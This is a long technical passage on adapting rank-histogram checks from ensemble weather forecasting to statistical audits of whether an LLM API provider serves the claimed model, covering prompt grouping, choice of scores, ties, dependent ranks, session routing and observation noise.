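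Using the ensemble to form the groups seems safer, but it can make a perfect ensemble look unreliable. Bröcker initially suggested it for ensembles that are not too small, and *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) later showed the problem. In the simplest case, one ensemble member and one observation are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the forecaster keeps only occasions on which the member is above the median, the observation falls below the member three quarters of the time, because selecting high members doesn't raise the observations.

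The effect shrinks as the number of reference responses per prompt, m, grows. Suppose an auditor groups prompts by whether their reference responses have a high or low average score. In the worst case, where all prompts have the same true average, this grouping creates a false shift of about 0.8/√m standard deviations. At m = 100 the shift is 0.08, which an audit of 100 queries would rarely detect. At m = 10 it is 0.25, and an audit with about 80 queries per group would have an even chance of producing a false accusation.

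Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue describe two safe ways to stratify. External stratification uses information available before the observation and separate from the ensemble members, such as another forecast. Internal stratification uses all m + 1 values, including the observation, but in a way that doesn't depend on which value is which. Their split at Beauvais used the average of all m + 1 values. Reordering exchangeable values doesn't change their average, so every rank stays equally likely within each group.

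### Choosing groups of prompts

External stratification is easy in an API audit, where several groupings are possible before the first paid query:

- Topic and language depend only on the prompt. They suit a suspicion that the provider fine-tuned the model on one domain or routes some subjects to a cheaper model.
- The reference model's entropy for the first token of the response measures how uncertain it is about how to begin. The auditor can calculate it exactly from the prompt, without drawing a response.
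- The average log-rank score or the average entropy over a whole response requires sampled responses. The auditor should generate a second batch for this purpose and leave it out of the ranking, which removes the false shift that Siegert and colleagues found.

Grouping prompts by entropy is a promising way to detect quantization. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4-bit quantization reduced confidence most on questions where the full model was already unsure. It also cites a study that found the largest changes in token probabilities where entropy was high. If this also holds for the prompts in an audit, the high-entropy group would contain most of the difference, and including the other prompts would mainly dilute it.

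Grouping prompts helps only to the extent that it separates those that shift in opposite directions. If 80% of the prompts in each of two groups shift one way and 20% shift the other, the net shift in each group is 60% of the full shift, and detection takes nearly three times as many queries as with perfect groups. If the provider chooses the direction at random for each request, every group's histogram has the same shallow U shape as the pooled histogram, so splitting the prompts does not help.

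### What splitting costs

Splitting 100 queries into k groups leaves 100/k in each, and testing every group raises the chance of a false alarm. If the groups are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, an honest provider would fail at least one test 10% of the time with two groups, 19% with four and 40% with ten. The Bonferroni correction prevents this increase by dividing the significance level by k, so four groups are each tested at 1.25%.

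The auditor can also add up the groups' ω² values and base a single decision on the sum. The groups' results can't cancel there because ω² is never negative. For an honest provider, the sum has a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.75 with two groups, 1.24 with four and 2.54 with ten.

The table gives approximate power for 100 queries when the target's scores shift by 0.3 standard deviations on every prompt, in the same direction within each group.

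| Groups | Queries per group | Separate tests with correction | Sum of ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 50 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 25 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 25% | 45% |

If every group shifts in the same direction, splitting the prompts only reduces power. Two groups with a combined statistic have 70% power, compared with 80% for the pooled test. If half the groups shift up and half shift down, power with two or more groups stays the same, but the pooled test's power drops to about 5%. In the example with shifts of half a standard deviation, two separate tests of 50 queries would detect the difference about 98% of the time, compared with 7% for the pooled test.

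Separate tests do better when the fault is confined to one group. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the scores by one standard deviation on one topic out of four. With 100 queries, the pooled test would detect the shift about 60% of the time, and separate tests about 98%. Separate tests also indicate which topic to investigate.

An auditor who doesn't know what to expect can run the pooled test and the combined test at 2.5% each. For a shared shift of 0.3 standard deviations, this lowers the pooled test's power from 80% to about 72%, but the combined test can detect differences that cancel between groups. Two to four groups is a sensible starting point, because using ten loses nearly half the power against a shared shift.

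Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue's combined test uses a chi-square statistic. If the ranks are independent, the auditor can add the ordinary X² values of L groups, and the total has L times the degrees of freedom of one group. With 101 possible ranks and 25 queries per group, more than three quarters of each group's bins would be empty. The researchers avoid a similar problem by measuring only a slope and a U shape in each group, which gives 2L degrees of freedom. This version suits an audit that also needs to detect changes in spread. Their full method allows for weather forecasts whose ranks are dependent from day to day.

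The auditor has to fix the groups and the statistic before seeing any API responses. An auditor who tried grouping by topic, language and entropy in turn, then reported whichever gave the lowest p-value, would bring back the false alarms that the correction is meant to prevent. If a first audit suggests a new grouping, the auditor can test it on fresh queries. With four groups, about 50 queries per group are enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation 80% of the time.

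## What a single score per response leaves out

The rank-based uniformity test ranks only one number per response, its score. If the target and the reference model have the same distribution of scores on a prompt, the rank on that prompt is uniform, however different the responses are. When this is true of every prompt, the CvM distance D is zero in every group of prompts, so neither splitting the prompts nor sending more queries will reveal the difference.

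### Opposite answers with the same score

Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and the model answers in two tokens. The first is "Probably" or "Definitely", and the second is "not" or "fine". The reference model assigns a higher probability to "Probably" than to "Definitely", and a higher probability to "not" than to "fine".

| Response | Token positions | Log-rank score | Reference probability | Target probability |
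|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probably fine | 1, 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Definitely not | 2, 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Definitely fine | 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The target swaps the probabilities of "Probably fine" and "Definitely not", so 40% of users are told the medicine is fine, up from 15%. But both responses score 0.35, so that score still occurs 45% of the time and the ranks stay uniform.

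Other scores would detect the swap. The table shows how many queries each would need, by the 0.46/D rule, for a slightly better than even chance of detecting it if every prompt were like this one.

| Score | D | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0 | no number is enough |
| Log-likelihood | 0.0094 | 49 |
| 1 if the answer is "fine", otherwise 0 | 0.021 | 22 |
| Reference probability divided by target probability | 0.044 | 11 |

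For a score with only two values, D is (p − p′)²/3, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of the values. The score in the last row works best, but it requires the target's probabilities, which the API doesn't reveal.

Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019) studied rank tests for data such as text strings in *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*. They proved that if no two different strings tie, the ranks are uniform for every number of reference draws only when the two distributions are identical. The number of observations the test needs still depends heavily on how the strings are ordered.

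One of their examples uses strings of 16 binary digits. The reference distribution makes every string equally likely. The alternative produces only strings with an odd number of ones, but each digit is still 1 half the time. In dictionary order, every string with an odd number of ones is next to one with an even number, so the ranks are almost perfectly uniform. If the tester instead puts all the strings with an even number of ones first, every observation from the alternative falls in the upper half. D is then 1/12, and about six observations are enough to detect the difference.

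An auditor could therefore break ties between different responses alphabetically and use random numbers only for identical ones. In the medicine example, this would raise D from 0 to 0.0094. But the gain would mostly disappear over many prompts, because alphabetical order is unrelated to meaning and the shifts would go in both directions.

### Correct variables in the wrong combinations

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they check one variable at a time. Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that individual variables can have flat histograms even when combinations of them do not, because the ensemble has the right variances but the wrong covariances.

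Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns, measured as departures from normal, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An ensemble gets each town's distribution right but treats the towns as independent, so the histogram for each town is flat. The ensemble gives both the sum of the temperatures and the difference between them a variance of 2. The sum actually has a variance of 3.6, so with a large ensemble the observed sum falls in the lowest or highest tenth of the ranks 34% of the time instead of 20%, and its histogram is U-shaped. The difference actually has a variance of 0.4, so it falls in those tenths only 0.4% of the time, and its histogram is dome-shaped. A forecaster who checked only the individual towns would find no fault, but an electricity company that needs the total demand for heating would get forecasts that are far too confident.

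Smith and Hansen (2004), in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree*, tested for such faults using all the variables together. They treat each ensemble member as a point in space and find the shortest network of lines that connects the points. They then replace each member in turn with the observation and rank the length of the original network among the new lengths. In a simulation with two variables, they drew each observed variable from the correct distribution but independently of the other. The network histogram was not flat, even though a separate histogram for each variable would have been.

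They also examined 196 forecasts from the European Centre in 2001. A histogram for a single location could not show that the ensemble was unreliable, but the network histogram, which used all 69,173 values on the map, showed clear faults in forecasts only 24 hours ahead.

Log-rank is itself a combination, because it averages over the tokens of a response, so it can expose a change in how unusual tokens cluster. Suppose the target has the right distribution of token positions at each place in a 30-token response, but its unusual tokens tend to occur in the same responses. If the reference model's tokens are independent and the target's have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the average is 2.45 times as large. About 41% of the API responses would then fall in the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks.

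### Pre-rank functions

In forecasting, a pre-rank function is a rule that turns a forecast of many variables into one number. Forecasters apply it to the observation and to every ensemble member, then rank the results as usual. The function may use the whole set of values, as long as it treats the observation the same way as the members.

Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) proposed two such functions in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*. Average rank ranks the values of each variable separately and averages the ranks. Band depth measures how central the values are. With four members and one observation, it gives a variable 0 points for rank 1 or 5, 3 for rank 2 or 4, and 4 for rank 3, then averages the points across variables.

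Suppose the observed temperature is the lowest of the five values in the morning and the highest in the afternoon. Its average rank is 3, which is ordinary, but its band depth is 0, the most extreme value possible. If the observation were lowest at both times, the band depth would again be 0, but the average rank would be 1. Band depth therefore detects unusual values in either direction but, unlike average rank, does not separate warm errors from cold ones.

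Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger argue in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that forecasters should use several simple functions, each aimed at one property. They simulated 20-member forecasts with deliberate errors, using 10,000 cases for each error.

| Pre-rank function | What it measures | Errors it hardly registered |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Whether values tend to be high or low | Wrong variance |
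| Band depth | How central the values are | Direction of a bias |
| Location | Mean of the values | Wrong variance or correlation on a large grid |
| Scale | Variance of the values | Bias |
| Dependence | Similarity of neighbouring values | Bias, wrong variance |
| Isotropy | Whether values vary equally in all directions | Everything except direction |

On a grid of 30 by 30 points, only the isotropy function detected forecasts that varied too much in one direction. A function based on a standard measure of forecast accuracy gave a powerful test, but its histogram had almost the same shape for every kind of error, so it was little help in identifying the error.

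Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger also found the covariance problem in real forecasts, using 1,045 five-day forecasts of wind speed over central Europe. A standard correction at each grid point made the ordinary rank histogram much flatter, but the corrected forecasts still underestimated how similar wind speeds were at neighbouring points.

### What checks of Bayesian software add

Statisticians use ranks to check software for Bayesian inference, which estimates unknown parameters by combining data with a prior distribution. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data using those parameters, and run the software on the data. The software returns a sample of plausible parameters, and the true value should be equally likely to take any rank among them. Because a model can have many parameters, the statistician must choose a test quantity to rank, just as an auditor must choose a score.

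In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) found that this choice determines which errors the check can detect. They tested software that ignored the data and returned the prior. Every individual parameter passed, as the climatological forecaster did earlier. When they ranked the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters), the fault appeared after a handful of simulations. They also tested software that gave each of two parameters the right distribution but ignored the correlation of 0.8 between them. The individual parameters passed again, but their sum, difference and product all failed, and the likelihood failed first.

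The likelihood wasn't always the best choice. When the software ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point revealed the error fairly quickly. In another case, a mistake in the formula for the prior showed up quickly in the prior density and slowly in the likelihood. Modrák and colleagues recommend checking a few general quantities plus some aimed at likely mistakes.

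They also prove that, given enough simulations, any error would be detected by one quantity, the correct probability density divided by the density that the software actually uses. This quantity corresponds to the last score in the medicine example and has the same practical problem, because calculating it requires knowing both distributions.

### Several scores from the same responses

An auditor who saves the responses can score them again without any new API calls. The extra work is local, so an audit could include several scores that respond to different faults:

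- Log-rank is good at detecting a consistent shift towards more or less typical wording.
- Distance from the centre is the absolute gap between a response's log-rank score and the average of all m + 1 scores for that prompt. Like band depth, it turns a U-shaped histogram into a slope. In the earlier example of two halves that hide each other, it would need about 450 queries for 80% power instead of 1,200.
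- A check of content could record whether the response refuses the request or answers yes. It can detect changes in meaning that leave log-rank unaffected.
- A probability ratio suits an auditor who suspects a particular substitute, such as a 4-bit copy. The auditor runs that copy locally and divides the reference model's probability for each response by the copy's.

If the suspicion is right, the probability ratio tends to be lower for API responses on every prompt where the two models differ, so the differences add up across prompts instead of cancelling. The ratio also works when the provider substitutes the model on only some requests, because the substitution rate doesn't change how the ratio orders the responses. If the suspicion is wrong, the score may detect very little.

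Modrák and colleagues describe another way to stop differences from cancelling. If an earlier audit suggested that the target scores too high on conversations and too low on code, the auditor can reverse the sign of the score on coding prompts so that both shifts push the ranks in the same direction. With shifts of half a standard deviation, a new audit would need about 35 queries for 80% power. Reversing the sign also avoids the drawback of splitting.

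As with groups of prompts, the auditor must fix the scores in advance and correct for the number of tests. With three scores, the Bonferroni correction tests each at 1.67%. If the log-rank test would detect a shift 80% of the time as the only test, the correction lowers that to about 66%, and restoring it would take about a third more queries. Sequential audits need a similar correction. With three separate bets, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger would require a bet's balance to reach $60 instead of $20 before rejecting the hypothesis it tests.

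The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the scores are correlated. In the wind forecasts, the ranks from the average-rank and location functions had a correlation of 0.95, so using both added little information. The five scores that Zhu and colleagues compared before choosing log-rank are probably correlated too, because they all come from the reference model's token probabilities. Checking the content of the responses would add more information than adding another of these scores.

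The auditor can account for the overlap by simulation. For each prompt, the auditor picks one of the m + 1 responses at random and treats it as the API response, then runs all the tests and records the smallest p-value. An honest provider's responses are exchangeable with the reference responses, so repeating this thousands of times shows which smallest p-values to expect from an honest provider. The auditor rejects the provider's claim if the smallest p-value in the real audit is lower than 95% of the simulated ones.

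Two scores can also pass separately when their combination is wrong, as with the two towns. *Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) introduces a two-dimensional rank histogram that counts both ranks together in a grid. The grid needn't be flat even for a perfect ensemble, so the forecaster compares it with a second grid, made by treating each member in turn as the observation. An auditor could do the same with the reference responses. This would suit a larger audit, because 100 queries would average only four per cell in a five-by-five grid. No finite list of scores can rule out every difference, but the remaining differences become more contrived as the list grows.

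### Prompts that always get the same answer

Scores also can't distinguish two models that always give the same response to a prompt. If a prompt asks for the capital of France in one word, all 100 reference responses and the API response may be "Paris". All the scores then tie, and random tie-breaking makes r uniform even if the provider is using a different model.

Rainfall forecasts have the same problem on dry days. Jacobson, Kleiber and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond univariate calibration*, rank forecasts by the fraction of a map where rainfall exceeds a threshold. On a dry day that fraction is zero for the observation and every ensemble member, so the rank is purely random. They consider such days completely uninformative and say forecasters can discard them.

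Enough ties can hide large errors. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested an older pre-rank function that counts how many members are at or below a given member in every variable. With 15 variables, hardly any member was below another in all of them, so most of the counts tied. The histogram looked nearly flat even when the ensemble had half or twice the correct standard deviation.

Let d now be the fraction of an audit's prompts on which all responses get the same score (earlier, d was the size of a shift). These prompts dilute the histogram just as genuine responses do under partial substitution, so the CvM distance is multiplied by (1 − d)². The table shows how many queries are needed for 80% power if the scores on the remaining prompts shift by half a standard deviation.

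| Fraction of tied prompts, d | Queries if the auditor keeps all prompts | Queries if the auditor discards ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 880 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 3,500 | 350 |

The auditor can safely discard a prompt if all m + 1 scores are equal, because this rule treats the API response like any other. The auditor must not discard a prompt merely because the m reference scores are equal, since a different API score may be the best evidence in the audit.

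### Temperature, length and the choice of prompts

Even without complete ties, a prompt tells the auditor little if one answer dominates. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and quantization raises the log-probability of the more likely one by 0.5 relative to the other. If every prompt behaved the same way, the audit would need these numbers of queries for a slightly better than even chance of detection:

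| Probability of the main answer | After quantization | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 92 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 300 |
| 0.98 | 0.988 | 23,000 |

A lower temperature makes the main answer more dominant, but it also magnifies differences in log-probability. Halving the temperature doubles the difference of 0.5 to 1. If the two answers are equally likely, the audit then takes about 26 queries instead of 92. If the main answer starts at a probability of 0.80, halving the temperature raises it to 0.94 before quantization, and the audit takes about 1,000 queries instead of 300. The temperature of 0.5 in the standard setup could therefore reduce the number of queries needed on some prompts and increase it on others. At temperatures near zero, almost every prompt produces ties unless the two models disagree about the most likely token.

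The 30-token limit also creates ties, because responses that differ only after the 30th token get the same score. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, 74% of responses have the same first 30 tokens. At 100 tokens, the share falls to 37%. Longer responses cost more, since API providers usually charge by the token, but they may be cheaper than sending many more prompts.

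Ties might explain part of the rank test's poor result for the 4-bit Gemma on coding prompts. If ties were the only cause and everyday conversations had none, a little over half of the coding prompts would have to tie completely. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often complete ties occurred.

The auditor can avoid many ties by choosing prompts on which the reference model has high entropy. First-token entropy is quick to calculate but can mislead, because a model may always begin with the same phrase and vary later, or vary only its greeting. It is better to generate about 20 local responses to each candidate prompt and keep the prompts with many different scores. As when grouping prompts, the auditor should leave these responses out of the ranking.

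Selecting high-entropy prompts narrows what the audit covers, because a provider could pass the audit on open-ended prompts and still give different answers to factual questions. Prompts with one dominant answer are also useful for catching a very different model. If the reference model always writes "Paris" and the target writes something less typical 10% of the time, the audit needs about 140 queries, the same as for a blatant substitute at q = 0.1. An auditor worried about both quantization and replacement could choose mostly high-entropy prompts, add a group with predictable answers, and test the two groups separately.

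## When the ranks are not independent

The query counts and p-values so far assume that ranks from different prompts are independent. Weather forecasters often can't assume this, because warm spells last for days and cover whole regions. An ensemble that is too cold today will probably be too cold tomorrow and in the next town. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* therefore says that significance tests need cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. A forecaster who adds a count for every grid cell at every run quickly collects thousands of ranks, but many of them record the same weather.

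### Slopes that come from persistence

Marzban and colleagues simulated the problem with autoregressive series, in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. They generated series of 1,000 values for the observation and for ten ensemble members. All the series followed the same distribution, so the ensemble had no bias. One histogram still had a pronounced slope, which a forecaster would normally read as bias.

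The researchers describe that histogram as somewhat extreme. When they repeated the simulation 20 times and plotted the range of counts for each rank, the results were consistent with a flat histogram. Persistence therefore makes large random tilts more common without favouring a particular direction. A stretch of high observations, for example, adds many high ranks in a row. In this simulation, neighbouring ranks have a correlation of about 0.64, and the average of 1,000 ranks varies as much as the average of about 190 independent ones.

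A forecaster has only one record of the real weather and can't rerun it, so Marzban and colleagues used a block bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap builds many artificial records by drawing cases at random from the real one, with replacement, then checks how much the result varies between them. Drawing single cases would break up the warm and cold spells, so a block bootstrap draws whole stretches of the record. For their 19 years of forecasts, the researchers used blocks of one season, about three months, and found that the block length made little difference.

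Another approach keeps the chi-square test but changes its cut-off. Wilks published cut-offs for autoregressive series in 2004, and Marzban and colleagues applied them to the rescaled forecasts for their weather stations. The cut-offs were at most 21, while the middle half of the stations had chi-square values of 200 to 500 for temperature and 300 to 500 for wind speed, so dependence could not explain how uneven the histograms were.

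### How long the dependence lasts

*Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems Under Serial Dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) showed that reliability limits the dependence between ranks. Suppose a forecaster issues a ten-day forecast every day. The forecasts for 20 and 21 June go out on 10 and 11 June, so nine days of unforeseen weather affect both outcomes. If those days are unexpectedly warm, both observations will probably rank high. The forecasts for 20 and 30 June share no such days, because the second goes out on 20 June, when the first outcome is already known.

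More generally, a reliable ensemble gives every rank the same probability whatever the forecaster knew when issuing the forecast. If the forecaster knew all the earlier outcomes, each rank must be independent of every rank at least one lead time earlier, where the lead time is how far ahead the forecast looks. With a lead time of one step, all the ranks are independent and the ordinary chi-square test is valid. The ensemble members in the simulation by Marzban and colleagues did not use past observations, so the ranks did not have to be independent in this way.

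Jolliffe and Primo's test for slopes and U shapes assumes independent ranks. Bröcker adapted it for longer lead times. He estimates from the record how much the result for each shape would vary if the ensemble were reliable, including the correlations between days less than one lead time apart. He then scales the results by that variation and compares them with the usual chi-square distribution.

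He tried the adapted test on a simulated ensemble with seven members, 100 forecasts and a lead time of ten steps. The ensemble was reliable by construction, but the ordinary chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.0019. The adapted test gave 0.72. Over 1,000 repetitions with 400 forecasts each, the adapted test's p-values were evenly spread, as they should be, while the ordinary test's were too low.

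The correction doesn't always matter. In a second experiment, with 300 simulated forecasts of fluid flow at a lead time of 20 steps, the p-value for a slope was 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it.

Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue extended the method to histograms split into groups. With 50 members and three groups there are 153 bins, which would require estimating more than 11,000 covariances. They test only for a slope and a U shape in each group, which leaves six numbers. To get a pessimistic estimate of how many independent forecasts they have, they divide the number of forecasts by the lead time. Their 361 five-day forecasts would then be worth about 72 independent ones, enough to estimate the covariances with an error of roughly 25%.

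### Similar prompts cause no false alarms

An audit of an honest API resembles a forecast with a lead time of one step. For each prompt, the API draws its response independently of its earlier responses, and the auditor draws a new set of m reference responses. The m + 1 responses are exchangeable whatever the earlier ranks were, so the ranks are uniform and independent.

This holds even if the prompts are nearly identical. An auditor could ask for a pancake recipe 100 times, and the ranks would still be independent as long as the auditor generated fresh reference responses each time. The auditor could also choose each prompt after seeing the previous ranks without making the ranks dependent. The ranks also remain independent in a multi-turn conversation, provided the auditor generates the reference responses from the same conversation history that the API received.

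Hamill's warning about spacing therefore does not apply to the prompts when the auditor is testing whether the provider is honest. But similar prompts do narrow what the audit examines. Suppose a provider has altered the model's behaviour on 5% of topics. An audit with 100 prompts on independently chosen topics has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected topic. If the 100 prompts are ten variations on each of ten topics, the chance is only 40%. An honest provider would be equally likely to fail either audit, but passing the second would be much weaker evidence about the provider's other traffic.

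### Several responses ranked against the same references

The ranks are not independent if the auditor buys several responses to one prompt and ranks them all against the same m reference responses. If those references happen to have unusually low scores, the API responses to that prompt will all rank too high.

If the provider is honest and there are no ties, the size of the correlation follows from counting how many references score below each API response.

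1. Take two API responses and one reference. The reference scores below both if it is the lowest of the three, which has probability 1/3. If the two comparisons were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The difference, 1/12, is the covariance that one shared reference contributes.
2. Comparisons with two different references are independent, so they contribute nothing. The covariance between the two counts is therefore m/12.
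3. Each count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, which gives it a variance of m(m + 2)/12.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 1/(m + 2).

With k responses per prompt, the variance of the average rank is larger than for independent ranks by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)/(m + 2)

| Responses per prompt, k | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
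| 2 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 52 | 5.25 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.25 | 1.97 | 1.10 |

Using ten responses per prompt raises the variance by about 9% at m = 100 and by 75% at m = 10. The corrected formula for r gives almost the same correlation, m/(m + 1)². The mean of the Cramér–von Mises statistic ω² rises by a similar factor. An audit at the 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of about 6% at m = 100 and about 15% at m = 10.

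The row for 52 responses corresponds to an auditor who saves one set of references and sends the same prompts every week for a year. Each weekly audit is valid by itself, because it contains one response per prompt. But the errors from the saved references recur every week, so at m = 100 the variance of the year's average rank is 50% higher than it would be if the ranks were independent.

Generating new references for every API response removes the correlation and takes no more computing than the standard setup. To save computing time, an auditor can instead use the same references for all k API responses to a prompt and simulate the null distribution as with several scores, except that each simulation randomly picks k of the m + k responses to each prompt to stand in for the API's.

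### Cached replies and fixed seeds

Some shared causes are outside the auditor's control. A provider may save a reply and return it whenever it receives the same prompt. If an auditor sends ten prompts ten times each and every repeat of a prompt returns that prompt's saved reply, only ten of the 100 ranks are independent. ω² is then ten times as large as it would be for the ten distinct replies alone, and an honest provider would fail the test about 90% of the time.

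With one query per prompt, caching does not cause this problem. Even if another customer sent the prompt first, the saved reply is one draw from the model, so its rank is uniform. But a later audit with the same prompts would add no information, because the API would return the same replies.

Caching responses would affect the MMD test much more than the rank test, because the MMD test uses several responses per prompt. Prompt caching, which Zhu and colleagues mention, usually means instead that the provider stores the intermediate calculations for a prompt's text and reuses them. This saves time but still lets the model draw a new response.

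A fixed seed can make ranks dependent even when the prompts differ. Software draws tokens using a stream of random numbers, and the seed determines where the stream starts. If the software lists the tokens from most to least likely and uses one random number to pick a position along the list, a number close to 1 selects an unlikely token on every prompt. If all responses were one token long and the API restarted from the same seed for each request, the ranks would bunch together and an honest provider would usually fail the test. The ranks would bunch less tightly with longer responses, and the effect might be small with software that converts random numbers into tokens differently.

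Auditors can make the same mistake on their own hardware. If the local software restarts from the same seed for every prompt, the 100 sets of references may all be unusual in the same way. In the one-token example, they would act as a single set shared by all 100 prompts. The table gives a factor of 1.97 for that case, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 20%. The auditor should let the local random stream continue from one prompt to the next, and either leave the seed unset in API requests or change it for each request.

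### When a whole session goes to one model

The calculations for partial substitution assumed that the provider decides separately for each request whether to use the substitute. Zhu and colleagues define the problem so that this choice may depend on the prompt and on earlier interactions, but their simulated audits varied only q.

A provider may keep all of a user's requests in a session on the same server so that the server can reuse calculations stored from earlier in the conversation. If some servers run the claimed model and others run a cheaper one, a single routing choice then determines which model answers all 100 queries in a session. If q is the probability that a session goes to a server running the cheaper model, the auditor sees only replies from the claimed model with probability 1 − q.

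Take q = 0.2. An audit in one session has an 80% chance of meeting only the genuine model. If it does, the test rejects 5% of the time, as for any honest provider. If the session goes to the substitute and the test always detects it, the overall chance of rejection is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24

Sending more queries in the same session can't raise this figure. With ten sessions of ten queries each, the chance that all ten sessions go to the genuine model falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The table gives the approximate chance that the pooled rank test rejects, for a blatant substitute whose responses always score above their references and for one whose scores are half a standard deviation higher.

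| 100 queries at q = 0.2 | Only genuine replies | Blatant substitute | Half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 80% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 sessions | 11% | 70% | 20% |
| 100 sessions | almost 0% | 90% | 15% |

Spreading the queries across sessions greatly improves detection of the blatant substitute. A single session is slightly more likely to detect the subtler one. When 100 queries are spread out, the subtler substitute answers only about 20, too few to detect it reliably, but a single session that reaches it sends it all 100. This advantage disappears in larger audits. With about 875 queries, putting each in its own session would detect the subtler substitute 80% of the time, compared with 24% for a single session.

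Routing by session makes the ranks dependent only if the provider serves more than one model, so the ordinary test is still fair to an honest provider. In weather forecasting, by contrast, even a reliable ensemble can have dependent ranks. The main danger in an audit is overstating what a pass means. An auditor can calculate an upper bound on the CvM distance from 100 independent ranks, but if all 100 came from a single session, the bound would describe only the model behind that session.

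### Spreading the calls and resampling by session

The number of sessions now matters as much as the number of queries. To have a 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once, an auditor needs 14 sessions at q = 0.2, 29 at q = 0.1 and 299 at q = 0.01. An audit of 100 queries split into 20 sessions of five would have about a 1% chance of never reaching the substitute at q = 0.2, and a 36% chance at q = 0.05.

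An outsider can't see how the provider defines a session. The provider could route calls by conversation, account, network connection or time of day. If it switched to a cheaper model from 6 p.m. to 11 p.m., q would be about 0.2 with even traffic through the day, but an audit run in one afternoon would get no responses from the substitute. The auditor should spread the calls over several days at random hours, use more than one account where the provider's terms allow it, and assign prompts to sessions at random. If each session covered a different topic, the auditor could not tell whether the routing or the topic made a session unusual.

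If the auditor records which session each rank came from, they can also run a better test by treating sessions like groups of prompts and adding up the ω² values from each. A session of ten queries answered entirely by the blatant substitute contributes 3.33, which alone exceeds the cut-off of 2.54 for ten groups. At q = 0.2, this test raises the chance of detection from about 70% to 90%. It doesn't help detect the substitute that differs by half a standard deviation, because ten ranks are too few to reveal it in any one session.

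To estimate how much of the provider's traffic the substitute handles, the auditor should use a block bootstrap with sessions as the blocks. The auditor draws ten sessions at random, with replacement, from the ten in the audit, keeps all the ranks in each, recalculates the average rank, and repeats the whole process many times.

Suppose two of the ten sessions went to the blatant substitute and the overall average rank r is 0.6. Treating the 100 ranks as independent gives a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% interval for q of about 7% to 33%. Resampling by session gives a standard error of about 0.068 and an interval from 0 to about 47%. For estimating q, the 100 queries are therefore equivalent to only about 23 independent ones. If all 100 came from a single session, they would be equivalent to fewer than three, and the auditor couldn't discover this by resampling, because every artificial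 record would contain the same session.

The wider interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the provider is honest. If the provider were honest, the ranks within a session would be independent, and two sessions with only top ranks would be practically impossible. The auditor should use the ordinary test or the sum of ω² values to decide whether the provider is substituting another model, and the bootstrap to estimate how often.

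## Which deployments count as the same model

A perfect ensemble can produce a U-shaped rank histogram if the observations contain measurement errors. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that forecasters who ignore these errors may misread the histogram. An API audit has a similar problem, because honest providers run the same model with different hardware, software and default settings.

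### Noise in the observations

Ensemble members predict the true temperature, but a thermometer adds its own error, so its readings vary more than the members do. Suppose the members have a standard deviation of 1 and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a large ensemble, about 25% of the readings fall in the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks, compared with 20% if the thermometer had no error. If the error's standard deviation is also 1, the share is 36%.

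Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, tested this on the Lorenz model, three equations in which small errors grow as they do in the weather. They knew the true state, so they could add errors on purpose. Each experiment had 60,000 forecasts, and these six show the problem:

| Ensemble spread | Noise in observations | Noise added to members | Histogram |
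|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | no | flat |
| Correct | yes | no | U |
| Correct | yes | yes | flat |
| Too small | no | no | U |
| Too small | no | yes | U with a dome in the middle |
| Too small | yes | yes | U |

Noisy observations and too little spread produced almost the same U-shaped histogram. The effect of noisy observations can be corrected by adding random noise to every member before ranking, with the same standard deviation as the observation error. The members then predict the reading instead of the true value, so the reading is exchangeable with them again.

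The correction made a large difference to real forecasts of wave height. In three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the measurements from buoys and platforms fell outside the European Centre's ensemble, compared with the 3.8% expected for a perfect ensemble. After Saetra and colleagues added noise equal to 12% of the wave height, the figure dropped below 10%, so most of the apparent lack of spread had come from errors in the measurements. Forecasters who compare spread with error make an equivalent correction by subtracting the variance of the observation error, as Dirkson and Buehner describe.

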